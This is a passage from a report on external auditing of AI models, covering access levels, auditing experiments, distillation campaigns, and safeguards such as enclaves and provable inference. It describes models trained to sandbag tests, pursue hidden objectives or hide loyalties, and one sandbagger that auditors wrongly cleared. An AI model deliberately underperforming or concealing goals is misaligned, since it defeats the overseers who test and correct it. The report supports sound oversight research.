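|---|---|
| Nothing more | 35.5% |
| Write the start of the reply, have the model write the user's message, or have it continue raw text | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Write the start of the reply, with help from another model | 51.6% |
| Have the model write the user's message, with help from another model | 53.2% |
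| Have the model continue raw text, with help from another model | 58.0% |
| Alter the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote many varied prompts, ran them and returned the results. Without the helper, the agent rarely used its tools well, and in two thirds of the audits that offered raw text completion, the agent never tried it.

Five of the tools relied on activations. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents and had the weaker protection against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that were trained on conversations and had the same protection. On models with the stronger protection, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points, since a noisy tool can mislead the agent.

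Reading activations sometimes led the agent to a behavior it would otherwise have missed. One model was skeptical of AI regulation when a user brought up specific legislation. The agent found this in one of 16 audits using chat alone. It succeeded in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into recognizable features, and in 14 with a tool that describes activations in words. But it succeeded in 15 when it wrote the start of replies with the helper model. For another model, which gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, none of the white-box tools helped. Having the model write the user's messages revealed the behavior in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another.

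The comparison between black-box and white-box tools is not entirely fair. Several white-box tools read activations on only 50 generic prompts, while the best black-box tools used prompts written for the investigation, so some of the difference may come from the prompts. The agent also had no tool for gradient-guided search or fine-tuning.

Both research groups also apply the term "black-box" to methods that many customers cannot use. Some newer models reject conditional queries, and having the model write the user's message requires control over the conversation format. The results are therefore better evidence for grey-box access than for ordinary queries.

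A planted behavior may also be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident. The agent did best on models trained on documents, where raw text completion with the helper model succeeded in more than 80% of audits. On models trained on conversations with the stronger protection, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. *How to train your model organism* (2026) similarly found that black-box auditors succeeded more often with models that put their planted bias into words more often (a correlation of 0.79). *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it remains unclear whether gains from such tools carry over to natural behaviors.

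These experiments show that activations can give an auditor useful leads, but not that activations regularly reveal behavior that well-designed grey-box queries would miss.

### Fine-tuning and hidden ability

A model that does badly on a test of dangerous skills may lack the skill or may be hiding it, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors can tell the difference. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests. A second team, which did not know how the first had trained the models, had to work out which ones were sandbagging.

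In the first phase, the auditors spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, while random guessing would get 2.5 right on average. They suspected all three harmless models and described one of the sandbaggers as the only model that should be deployed.

The auditors had the weights throughout this phase but were not allowed to train the models or use gradients. A probe for deception, applied to the activations, correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models. It also raised false alarms on harmless models, and the auditors did not trust it enough to rely on it.

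In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. This time they classified two of the five correctly. They caught a sandbagger they had cleared earlier, because its performance rose sharply after they trained it on one correct example from a test. They didn't have time to train every model on every test. Taylor and colleagues think that with more time the auditors would probably have identified the other sandbagger and cleared another harmless model, although they formed this view after learning the answers.

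Fine-tuning on a single example from the same test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. But it sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This matters less to an auditor who wants to know what a model can do, because the score after fine-tuning is the relevant one, whatever caused the increase. Fine-tuning on different tests did not work, so the auditor needs a correct example of the skill being tested.

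The evidence comes from one team and two sandbagging models, both based on the same original model. Taylor and colleagues warn that deliberately trained sandbaggers may be easier to unlock than models that start sandbagging without such training. Still, the test separates the effect of fine-tuning from that of other white-box access better than most, because the auditors already had the weights when they failed, although the extra time could account for part of the improvement.

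### Training data and records of use

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams investigate it without knowing what the objective was. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the teams found it. According to Goyal and colleagues, the teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to API access failed. This is evidence that deeper access helps, but it does not show whether the weights or the training data helped. Because only one team was limited to an API, its failure could also be due to skill or luck.

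Training data probably helps on its own. If the training records of the medical chatbot contain bad advice about one rare drug, the auditor can ask five questions about that drug instead of sampling hundreds of thousands at random. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes black-box audits that failed to detect a model's hidden loyalty until the auditors knew whom it favored. However, a developer that planted a behavior could remove the evidence from the records, and some faults may have no obvious source in the data. None of these experiments gave auditors the training data without the weights, so the effect of the training data alone remains unmeasured.

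The case for deployment data is stronger, because real inputs quickly expose any trigger that is common in use, even if it is very rare in tests. But deployment data cannot reveal a failure that depends on a situation no user has yet encountered, so an auditor looking for such failures needs another way to choose queries.

The evidence for the four kinds of access is therefore uneven. It is strongest for deployment data when the auditor wants to measure failures in actual use. Experiments support fine-tuning as a way to bring out hidden abilities, though it is less reliable for proving that a model hid them. Training data probably helps auditors aim their questions, but none of these experiments tested it alone. Reading activations has produced some useful leads, but the agents in *AuditBench* could usually match or beat them with better prompts. None of the experiments tested the part of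 Casper and colleagues' argument about gradient-guided search.

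## Could an auditor's query budget be used to copy the model?

An auditor who can predict a model's answer to every input has a working copy of it, even without recovering any parameters. Estimating only the model's failure rate doesn't give the auditor a copy, because many different models share the same rate. For example, an auditor who knows that the medical chatbot answers 10% of questions dangerously could guess "safe" every time and be right for 90% of questions, but couldn't use that rate to reproduce any of the chatbot's replies.

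However, the auditor also has the model's replies, and someone could train another model on them. The risk of copying therefore depends on the audit's records as well as its conclusion.

### When auditing and copying are the same task

Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018) formalized the link between learning and copying in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*. In their definition of an extraction attack, the attacker knows the hypothesis class, chooses at most q inputs, sees the model's answers and produces a candidate copy. The attack has confidence γ if, for every model in the class, the copy's error is at most ε with probability at least γ.

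Suppose a method can learn any model in a class using membership queries on any input, including invented ones. It needs q(ε, δ) queries to reach an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. An attacker can run the same method against the developer's service and extract the model with the same number of queries, error and confidence. Conversely, an attack that works on every model in the class is by definition a method for learning the class. A lower bound on the queries needed to predict the model everywhere therefore applies equally to auditors and attackers, as long as both get the same kind of response.

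Copying a simple model can take few queries. Chandrasekaran and colleagues discuss a method that learns a linear classifier with d features to within an error of ε from about 2d log(1/ε) yes-or-no answers, which is fewer than 300 for 20 features and an error of 0.01. Learning the classifier from random examples takes about d/ε of them, ignoring constants and logarithms, so even the 738 random queries used to measure a single rate could produce a copy of a 20-feature classifier that is wrong on about 3% of cases.

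Large neural networks are far more flexible, so copying them should take many more answers. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) casts doubt on reports that attackers copied complex models with few queries, such as a language classifier extracted with about 2,000. It argues that these results mostly reflect data the attackers already had. If so, a developer that gives an auditor a large sample of real user questions may help a potential copier more with the questions than with the model's answers.

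### Campaigns to copy commercial chatbots

Companies that want to copy a chatbot's abilities use distillation, training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". The student learns some of the teacher's skills without receiving its weights. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) says that distillation can speed up or replace parts of a developer's training process but cannot "steal" a model wholesale. Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board.

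Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude through over 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and a reply.

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers against a rubric, and rewriting politically sensitive questions to avoid censorship |
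| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning as an agent, using tools and computers, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding as an agent, and using and coordinating tools |

DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces data for training a model to reason. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

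Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reports on a later and even larger case. In a letter, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of using almost 25,000 accounts to make over 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June 2026.

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused the same four companies and two others, StepFun and Z.AI. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies call distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They also say the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them.

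In a statement about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, which CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected such accusations as lacking evidence and said that many US companies have distilled Chinese models. Chinese officials were more conciliatory in private talks in July, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was only one factor in the developers' progress, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

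Anthropic supplied the numbers of exchanges. It has a commercial interest in the dispute and decided which exchanges to count. It cites internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. Toner finds strong evidence that Chinese companies distill American models, but thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. Even if distillation's contribution is modest, the campaigns give some idea of how many exchanges a company will try to collect to copy a chatbot's skills.

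### Comparing the numbers

The table sets the campaigns beside the audit budgets calculated earlier, all for 95% confidence.

| Exchanges | Purpose |
|---|---|
| 738 | Audit: estimate one failure rate to within 5 percentage points |
| 2,996 | Audit: see a failure that occurs once in 1,000 queries |
| 18,445 | Audit: estimate one failure rate to within 1 percentage point |
| About 79,500 | Audit: estimate a rate to within 5 points every week for a year |
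| Over 150,000 | Copying: DeepSeek's campaign |
| About 300,000 | Audit: see a failure that occurs once in 100,000 queries |
| Over 3.4 million | Copying: Moonshot's campaign |
| Over 13 million | Copying: MiniMax's campaign |
| Over 28.8 million | Copying: Alibaba's campaign |
| About 30 million | Audit: see a failure that occurs once in 10 million queries |

DeepSeek's campaign, the smallest of the four, used about 200 times as many exchanges as an audit that estimates a single rate. But a blind search for a failure that occurs once in 10 million queries would need slightly more exchanges than Alibaba's campaign used.

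Auditors who already suspect a particular topic can avoid such a search. Audits look most like copying when the auditor has no idea where the failure might be.

### How much a student learns

*NaturalThoughts* (Li, Emad and colleagues, 2025) measured how a student model improves as it trains on more of its teacher's outputs. The students were Llama models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, including the reasoning that led to each answer. The table gives the students' scores for randomly selected training examples. GPQA-Diamond contains 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, on which guessing scores about 25%. MATH-500 contains 500 mathematics problems.

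| Teacher outputs | Llama 8B on GPQA-Diamond | Llama 8B on MATH-500 | Llama 70B on GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 49.1% | Not reported |
| 1,000 | 37.1% | 57.8% | 63.5% |
| 10,000 | 37.6% | 61.3% | 65.6% |
| 100,000 | 42.5% | 67.5% | 67.6% |
| 500,000 | 48.3% | 72.3% | Not reported |

The smaller student gained 19.3 points on GPQA-Diamond, 8.1 of them from the first 1,000 outputs. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that fewer than 1,000 carefully chosen examples are often enough to improve a student's reasoning substantially.

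An ordinary audit involves about a thousand exchanges, and even that many transcripts could have some value to a rival. But small sets of examples may mostly teach a student model to use abilities it already has. Any customer can also buy a thousand answers, so refusing them to an auditor does little to protect a developer unless the auditor would get something customers do not.

Studies disagree about how long the gains continue. Li and colleagues saw no plateau up to 500,000 examples. In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), a Llama 8B student's average score on five tests rose from 71.8% with 16,500 examples to 79.7% with 88,900. But the last two increases in data added only 0.3 and 0.4 points.

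How a company collects the examples can matter as much as how many it collects. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, built a series of datasets to train student models with 7 billion parameters. Scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose from 12.7% with 17,000 examples to 25.3% with 114,000 and 38.7% with about a million. The final dataset was only slightly larger, at 1.2 million examples, but the score rose to 53.3%. The researchers had also run over a thousand experiments to improve their method.

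A stronger teacher does not always produce a better student. Guha and colleagues trained better students with QwQ-32B as the teacher than with DeepSeek-R1, although QwQ-32B scored lower on the tests they were targeting. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that improving the teacher past some point can make the student worse, because the student can no longer imitate it well.

### Why equal numbers of queries carry different risks

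How useful a model's replies are for training a copy depends heavily on the questions. Guha and colleagues had the same teacher model answer coding questions from different sources, then trained student models on 31,600 examples from each. The students' average scores on coding tests were 27.5 with one source and 7.0 with another. Anthropic describes distillation traffic as huge numbers of repetitive prompts, concentrated on the abilities most valuable for training. An audit of dangerous medical advice would produce many replies about drugs and symptoms, which would be of little use for training a coding agent. An audit of coding or cyberattack skills would produce replies much closer to what the copying campaigns sought.

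Answers also vary in length. In experiments by Li and colleagues, students trained on final answers alone wrote replies of about 320 tokens, while students trained on full reasoning wrote about 8,700. At those lengths, an audit with 738 short replies yields about 240,000 tokens, and a dataset of 500,000 replies with full reasoning contains over 4 billion. If an auditor needs only the first word of each reply, 30 million queries produce about as many tokens as 3,400 replies with full reasoning.

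Visible reasoning makes each exchange more useful to a rival, but a rival can also train on final answers alone. On GPQA-Diamond, Li and colleagues' student model scored 29.0% before training, 34.0% after training on final answers only, and 37.6% after training on full reasoning. Final answers alone therefore produced more than half of the gain. Leaving out the reasoning did more harm in several other studies described in the survey, where students trained without it did much worse or generalized poorly.

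It is less clear how much logits add. Li and colleagues trained only on text, and they leave open whether their findings hold for on-policy distillation, in which the student writes part of a reply and then learns to match the teacher's logits for what comes next. A rival using this method would need the teacher to score text that the teacher did not write. An auditor needs the same access to measure the probability of a rare dangerous reply. The rival would learn how likely the teacher was to choose each of the student's words from even one log-probability per token. A service that scores any text for an auditor therefore needs closer control than one that returns only replies.

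Anyone who has the transcripts can also train a model on them. AsiaOne describes a 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and built 10,750 training examples in two languages. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that training repeatedly on a small set of reasoning examples improved student models more reliably than adding new examples. Publishing every transcript could therefore help many companies at once, but publishing only the measured rate would give them almost nothing to train on.

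### Defenses that get in the way of audits

Limiting queries per account could block an auditor without stopping companies from copying the model. In the three campaigns that Anthropic reported in February, accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, fewer than the 738 an auditor needs to estimate one rate. If a developer allowed 500 queries per account, the companies behind these campaigns would need about 32,000 accounts instead of 24,000, but an auditor with one account could not finish. Traffic was probably spread unevenly, so a limit would stop some heavy users. Still, one network that resold access ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them.

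Limiting how fast an auditor can query a model delays small audits less than large ones. At 100 queries a day, an auditor could estimate a rate in eight days, but a search that needs 300,000 queries would take more than eight years.

Developers can also look for suspicious patterns, such as thousands of variations of one prompt arriving from coordinated accounts. An auditor testing for discrimination might send such prompts, changing only the applicant's sex or race, and might spread them over several accounts so that the developer does not recognize the audit. Toner warns that many measures against distillation are likely to also flag legitimate activity. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts and security research programs, because operators often exploited them to set up fraudulent accounts. Independent auditors may rely on the same programs.

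Altering outputs harms an audit more than refusing to answer, because the auditor may not notice. The US agencies suggest that providers subtly alter their replies to suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. The Next Web objects that every ordinary customer flagged by mistake gets worse answers without knowing it. If an auditor is flagged by mistake, the audit measures a service that other customers do not get, and more queries will not correct the result.

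The exception for researchers only partly solves this problem, because a developer cannot inform auditors who test its model unannounced through ordinary accounts. As a compromise, the developer could record which replies it altered and disclose them after the audit. But the auditor would have to trust those records, and leaving out the altered replies could bias the estimate if the system tends to flag certain kinds of question.

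Altering a model's outputs also may not do much to stop copying. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling* compared student models trained on correct reasoning with student models trained only on reasoning that led to wrong answers. The best score on a 2024 mathematics competition was 40.0% with the wrong examples and 37.3% with the correct ones. The wrong examples contained the teacher model's ordinary mistakes, and a developer might be able to design alterations that do more damage. But the result suggests that a few subtle errors could spoil an audit while leaving the replies useful for training.

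A developer can make a yes-or-no model harder to copy by flipping some of its decisions at random. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that this raised the cost of copying a linear classifier from $0.09 to $3.65, about 40 times as much but still trivial. They also examined a defense that chooses which answers to alter based on the query, which resisted attacks that generate their own queries but failed against ordinary learning from random examples. They conclude that preventing extraction may require sacrificing accuracy.

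An auditor can correct for random flips if the developer reveals the flip rate. With one decision in ten flipped, estimating a rate to within 5 percentage points takes 1,153 queries instead of 738. Searching for rare failures becomes much harder. If real failures occur once in 1,000 decisions, the flips would create more than 100 times as many false ones.

An auditor who counts dangerous replies does not need to see the model's reasoning, but one checking whether the model recognized the test or concealed something may need it badly. Hiding the reasoning does not completely stop rivals from copying the model, because they can ask it to invent the reasoning behind its answer, as DeepSeek did. A developer could hide reasoning from customers and still show it to auditors under stricter conditions.

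### Defenses that leave the answers unchanged

A contract can prohibit copying without changing what the model returns. According to AsiaOne, distillation is not illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing systems. Such terms did little to stop companies that used fraudulent accounts. They should work better against an auditor whom the developer can identify and sue, and who would lose future work after a breach. The developer could give a registered auditor a higher query limit in return for a promise not to train on the replies or share them.

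The contract should not simply require the auditor to delete everything after the audit. The auditor needs the old questions and answers to show that a developer later changed the model, and other researchers may need them to check the results. The auditor could keep the questions and scores and leave the full answers with a regulator.

Logging also leaves the answers unchanged. If an auditor with permission to study medical advice starts requesting thousands of solutions to coding problems, the developer can see this and ask why. But the developer cannot tell from the logs what happens to the answers after the auditor receives them. The logs also record every audit question, so the next audit needs new questions.

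These measures seem sufficient for ordinary audits of a few thousand text replies. Toner argues that companies must not use concerns about intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information about risks, and that most of what the public and governments need to know, such as safety test results, overlaps little with trade secrets.

A blind search with 30 million queries needs a different arrangement, because its transcripts could be as valuable as those from a large copying campaign. The auditor could write the questions and supply an automated grader, and the developer could run both and return only the flagged replies. With a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, the auditor would receive about 3,000 replies instead of 30 million. But a dishonest developer could remove the few real failures among them, and spot checks would almost certainly miss this. The auditor would therefore need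 to control the grading, on machines where the developer cannot alter the results.

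## Can deep access be given without the model leaking?

An auditor can run computations on a model's weights without taking a copy. The developer keeps the weights on its own machines, lets the auditor's tests run there, and limits what information leaves. Access then conflicts with secrecy much less than it would if the developer had to hand over the weights.

LLaMA 65B is about 130 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. If an auditor asks it the usual 738 questions and gets 20-token replies, they carry at most about 28 kilobytes of information. Adding one log-probability per token would roughly double that, while full logits at every position would come to almost a gigabyte. A developer can therefore prevent theft of the whole model and still allow most tests by limiting the size of the output.

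A size limit doesn't protect small secrets, though, such as a model's width, which is a single number.

### A special API

A special API lets the auditor send requests over the internet to the developer's servers, which do the computing. Charnock and colleagues explain that such an API can offer some grey-box and white-box tools while the parameters stay on the servers. For the medical chatbot, it could return the log-probability of a written reply, the activations on a suspicious question, or the gradient for a trigger search.

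Some of these outputs reveal a lot about the weights. For a linear model, the gradient of the score with respect to the input is the list of weights, so one gradient from the two-feature lending model would reveal both its weights, 2 and −1. Gradients from a large network are harder to use this way, but Charnock and colleagues warn that gradients and activations make internal parameters easier to recover. The developer can reduce this leak by doing more of the computation itself. In a trigger search, the server could use the gradient to rank the two million possible one-token changes and return only the best hundred, which the auditor would test with ordinary queries.

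The developer can also log every request, limit each account to the tools the audit needs, and close it when the audit ends. The auditor still has to trust that the servers run the model customers will get and that the numbers they return are genuine. A developer willing to substitute one response for another could also falsify the activations.

### Secure rooms and embedded staff

An auditor can work in a secure room on the developer's premises, using the developer's devices. The developer can then allow tests that would be risky over the internet, such as collecting activations in bulk or fine-tuning a version of the model without its safeguards. The auditor leaves with only what they remember and notes the developer has checked. They can't memorize 130 gigabytes, but they may remember a valuable training trick that fits in one sentence.

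Charnock and colleagues list controls that other industries already use for such visits, including escorts, personnel screening and a ban on wireless connections for outside devices. The auditor has to rely on the developer's machines and software. After release, the auditor can check part of the work by sending the same questions through an ordinary customer account and comparing the replies.

Embedded auditors work at the company for weeks or months and can also read internal documents and question staff. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehavior, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. For example, an embedded auditor can find out whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs, which no computation on the weights would show.

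Auditors learn more about how a company works the longer they stay, and logs and output limits can't erase that knowledge. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who review several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. For instance, the nonprofit evaluator METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. An auditing organization can use separate teams for different companies, and the protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

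### Code that runs beside the weights

The auditor can instead write a program and send it to run where the weights are stored. This is possible even if the two sides distrust each other, using a secure enclave, a protected mode of a processor that encrypts code and data so that the machine's owner cannot read or change them. The enclave also signs a statement identifying the program that ran.

An enclave would suit the blind search with 30 million queries. The auditor sends it encrypted questions and the automated grader, and the developer loads the encrypted weights. The enclave returns the number of failures and the flagged replies, and the developer cannot remove any of them. The developer does not see the questions, so the auditor can reuse them.

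The developer has to make sure the program's output does not leak the weights. A failure rate reported to 15 decimal places could hide about 50 bits of them. If both sides agree beforehand to round the rate to the nearest tenth of a percentage point, it has only 1,001 possible values and can carry about 10 bits. At 10 bits per run, stealing LLaMA 65B would take about 100 billion runs. Returning flagged replies leaks more, so the two sides also need to agree on how many the program may return.

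Both sides have to trust the maker of the chip. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that an evaluator with close social ties to a developer cannot be a real check on it. An enclave at least replaces some of the trust in people with trust in hardware. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, hardware that certifies what it runs is available now, but the guarantee for the H100, a common data-center chip, does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. This matters in an audit because the developer usually has the chip in its own building. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves still require all parties to be online at once, and that such tools need to become more efficient for large computations.

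### Proofs about a private model

If the developer can prove cryptographically that a reply came from the committed weights, the auditor doesn't have to trust the developer's hardware.

Until recently, such proofs took too much computation to be practical for large models. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reported that the best of them were thousands of times slower than running the model. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a prototype called FlashProve. Pogorelec (2026) gives its overhead as 70 to 95 times in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Razzaq (2026) reports a speed of 110 tokens a second for Llama 4 Maverick on one H100 in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*. Maverick uses only a small part of its 400 billion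 parameters for each token, so a model of the same size that used them all would probably be slower.

At that speed, and with replies of 300 tokens, proving all 738 replies in an ordinary audit would take one chip about 34 minutes. The spot check of 299 customer replies would take about 14 minutes, compared with 25 hours at five minutes per proof. Proving 30 million replies would take one chip about two and a half years, or a thousand chips about a day.

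Proving every reply to customers is still too expensive for most services, but proving one in a thousand would increase a developer's computing costs by only 7% to 9.5%.

A proof hides the weights but not the replies, so someone can still train a copy of the model on the replies. It also doesn't show that a reply is safe or that the auditor asked the right questions. FlashProve covers inference (running the model), but a white-box auditor would also need proofs of gradients or fine-tuning.

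### What the standards ask for

Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice promise to give external evaluators "appropriate" access. The Code allows this to mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", but does not define these terms. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to match them.

| Level | Access to the model | Wording in the Code | When it might suit |
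|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with minimal information about the model | "Best practice" | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box, including logits, log-probabilities, sampling controls and fine-tuning on the auditor's data | "The state of the art" | A significant jump in abilities |
| AL3 | White-box, including full activations, gradients and fine-tuning with the auditor's own training objective | "More innovative" | A step change in abilities, or a release that depends on the audit |

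This is their own reading, and they expect the standards to change. If that reading is right, a developer could satisfy the Code with black-box access for some releases. White-box access at AL3 also does not require handing over the weights, since the auditor can use an API or work on site.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the same three levels, with logits at AL2 and full read access to the weights at AL3. The report comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, and draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the project.

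But they assign the model's raw reasoning to AL2, while Charnock and colleagues count it as black-box access. A contract for "AL1" access would therefore need to specify whose definition applies.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, rank audits by how much confidence they justify. At the lowest of their four assurance levels, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, AAL-4, auditors can rule out any deception large enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced, and say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. In the executive summary, they call for access to "model internals" in proportion to the audit, without specifying logits or weights. Several of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which have an interest in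 wider access.

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for external evaluations, including "sufficient technical access" for whatever the auditor is evaluating. Charnock and colleagues note that neither AEF-1 nor the Code explains concretely when an auditor needs each kind of access.

None of these frameworks defines its levels by number of queries. The Code sets a minimum time of 20 business days for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that external evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

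An auditor with more time can find rarer failures. A doctor who marks one reply a minute for eight hours a day gets through 2,400 replies in five working days and 9,600 in twenty. In five days, the auditor has a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs about once in 800 queries. Twenty days gives the same chance of seeing one that occurs about once in 3,200.

An automated grader removes that limit, but the auditor then needs permission to send queries fast enough. A search of 300,000 queries requires 15,000 a day over twenty working days, or 60,000 a day over five. A standard that grants full logits but sets the rate limit too low could therefore leave the auditor unable to finish a simple search.

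### What companies grant now

Anthropic announced in October that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like" access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, on company equipment, and can use internal tools.

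METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. The assessment relied far more on records and interviews than on logits or weights, so it is little evidence of what technical access METR had to the models.

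OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16, 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of three of them, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the fourth.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access described publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
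| Goodfire | Training runs and alignment | Model internals |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Sampling from relevant checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, including at least one that is only for internal use, with their raw reasoning, plus selected tests and many transcripts |

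Goodfire studies what happens inside models, so it presumably sees activations at least. Transluce's terms do not mention logits or weights. The exact technical access that METR and Apollo Research have does not appear to be public. No query budget appears to be public for any of the four organizations.

With much of this access, auditors see more of the company but not necessarily more of the model's internals. An auditor who samples from an unreleased checkpoint may still see only text, but can catch misbehavior that later training hides. Auditors don't always have to be embedded to get such access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an earlier exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning.

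Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's agreements but argues they fall short of a pledge by its chief executive, Sam Altman, to give embedded evaluators employee-level access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more during the six-week pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment in early 2027.

Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic and OpenAI, pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says its four agreements fulfill its commitments under the accord, according to Mowshowitz, who finds this plausible. The pledge, as Anthropic summarizes it, specifies no level of access, so a company might be able to keep it while granting very little access.

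### Leaks through the auditor

Even an honest auditor can cause a leak. The seven kinds of security risk that Hurel and colleagues list include stolen credentials and access that stays open after an audit. An auditor who tests a model without safeguards also learns how to get past them, and an attacker could use the auditor's notes even if the weights are protected.

Charnock and colleagues reply that a leak by an evaluator is unlikely and that developers can reduce the risk with short-lived accounts, encrypted transfers and confidentiality agreements. These measures take staff time, which developers may lack. The researchers suggest a dedicated liaison and standard terms to avoid negotiating every audit from scratch. Their case is plausible for a few well-secured auditors, but each additional organization with access gives attackers another target.

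### Redaction

Auditors worry that the same precautions will let a developer hide evidence. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in its study of research acceleration. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, say that evidence had been redacted, and describe in general terms what was missing. But it says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have interpreted it differently, and outsiders cannot check METR's interpretation.

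The redactions did not stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is some evidence that an embedded auditor can publish an unwelcome finding, though this finding would not have forced Anthropic to withdraw a product.

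OpenAI's assessors face similar limits. Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though OpenAI cannot request redactions just because a finding is unfavorable. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and Apollo thinks some of the most severe risks may arise with such models.

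Someone outside the audit team can still read the full findings. Transluce will give its unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving full reports to boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators. A regulator would be a better check than a board, because the board is part of the organization under audit.

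### Independence and time

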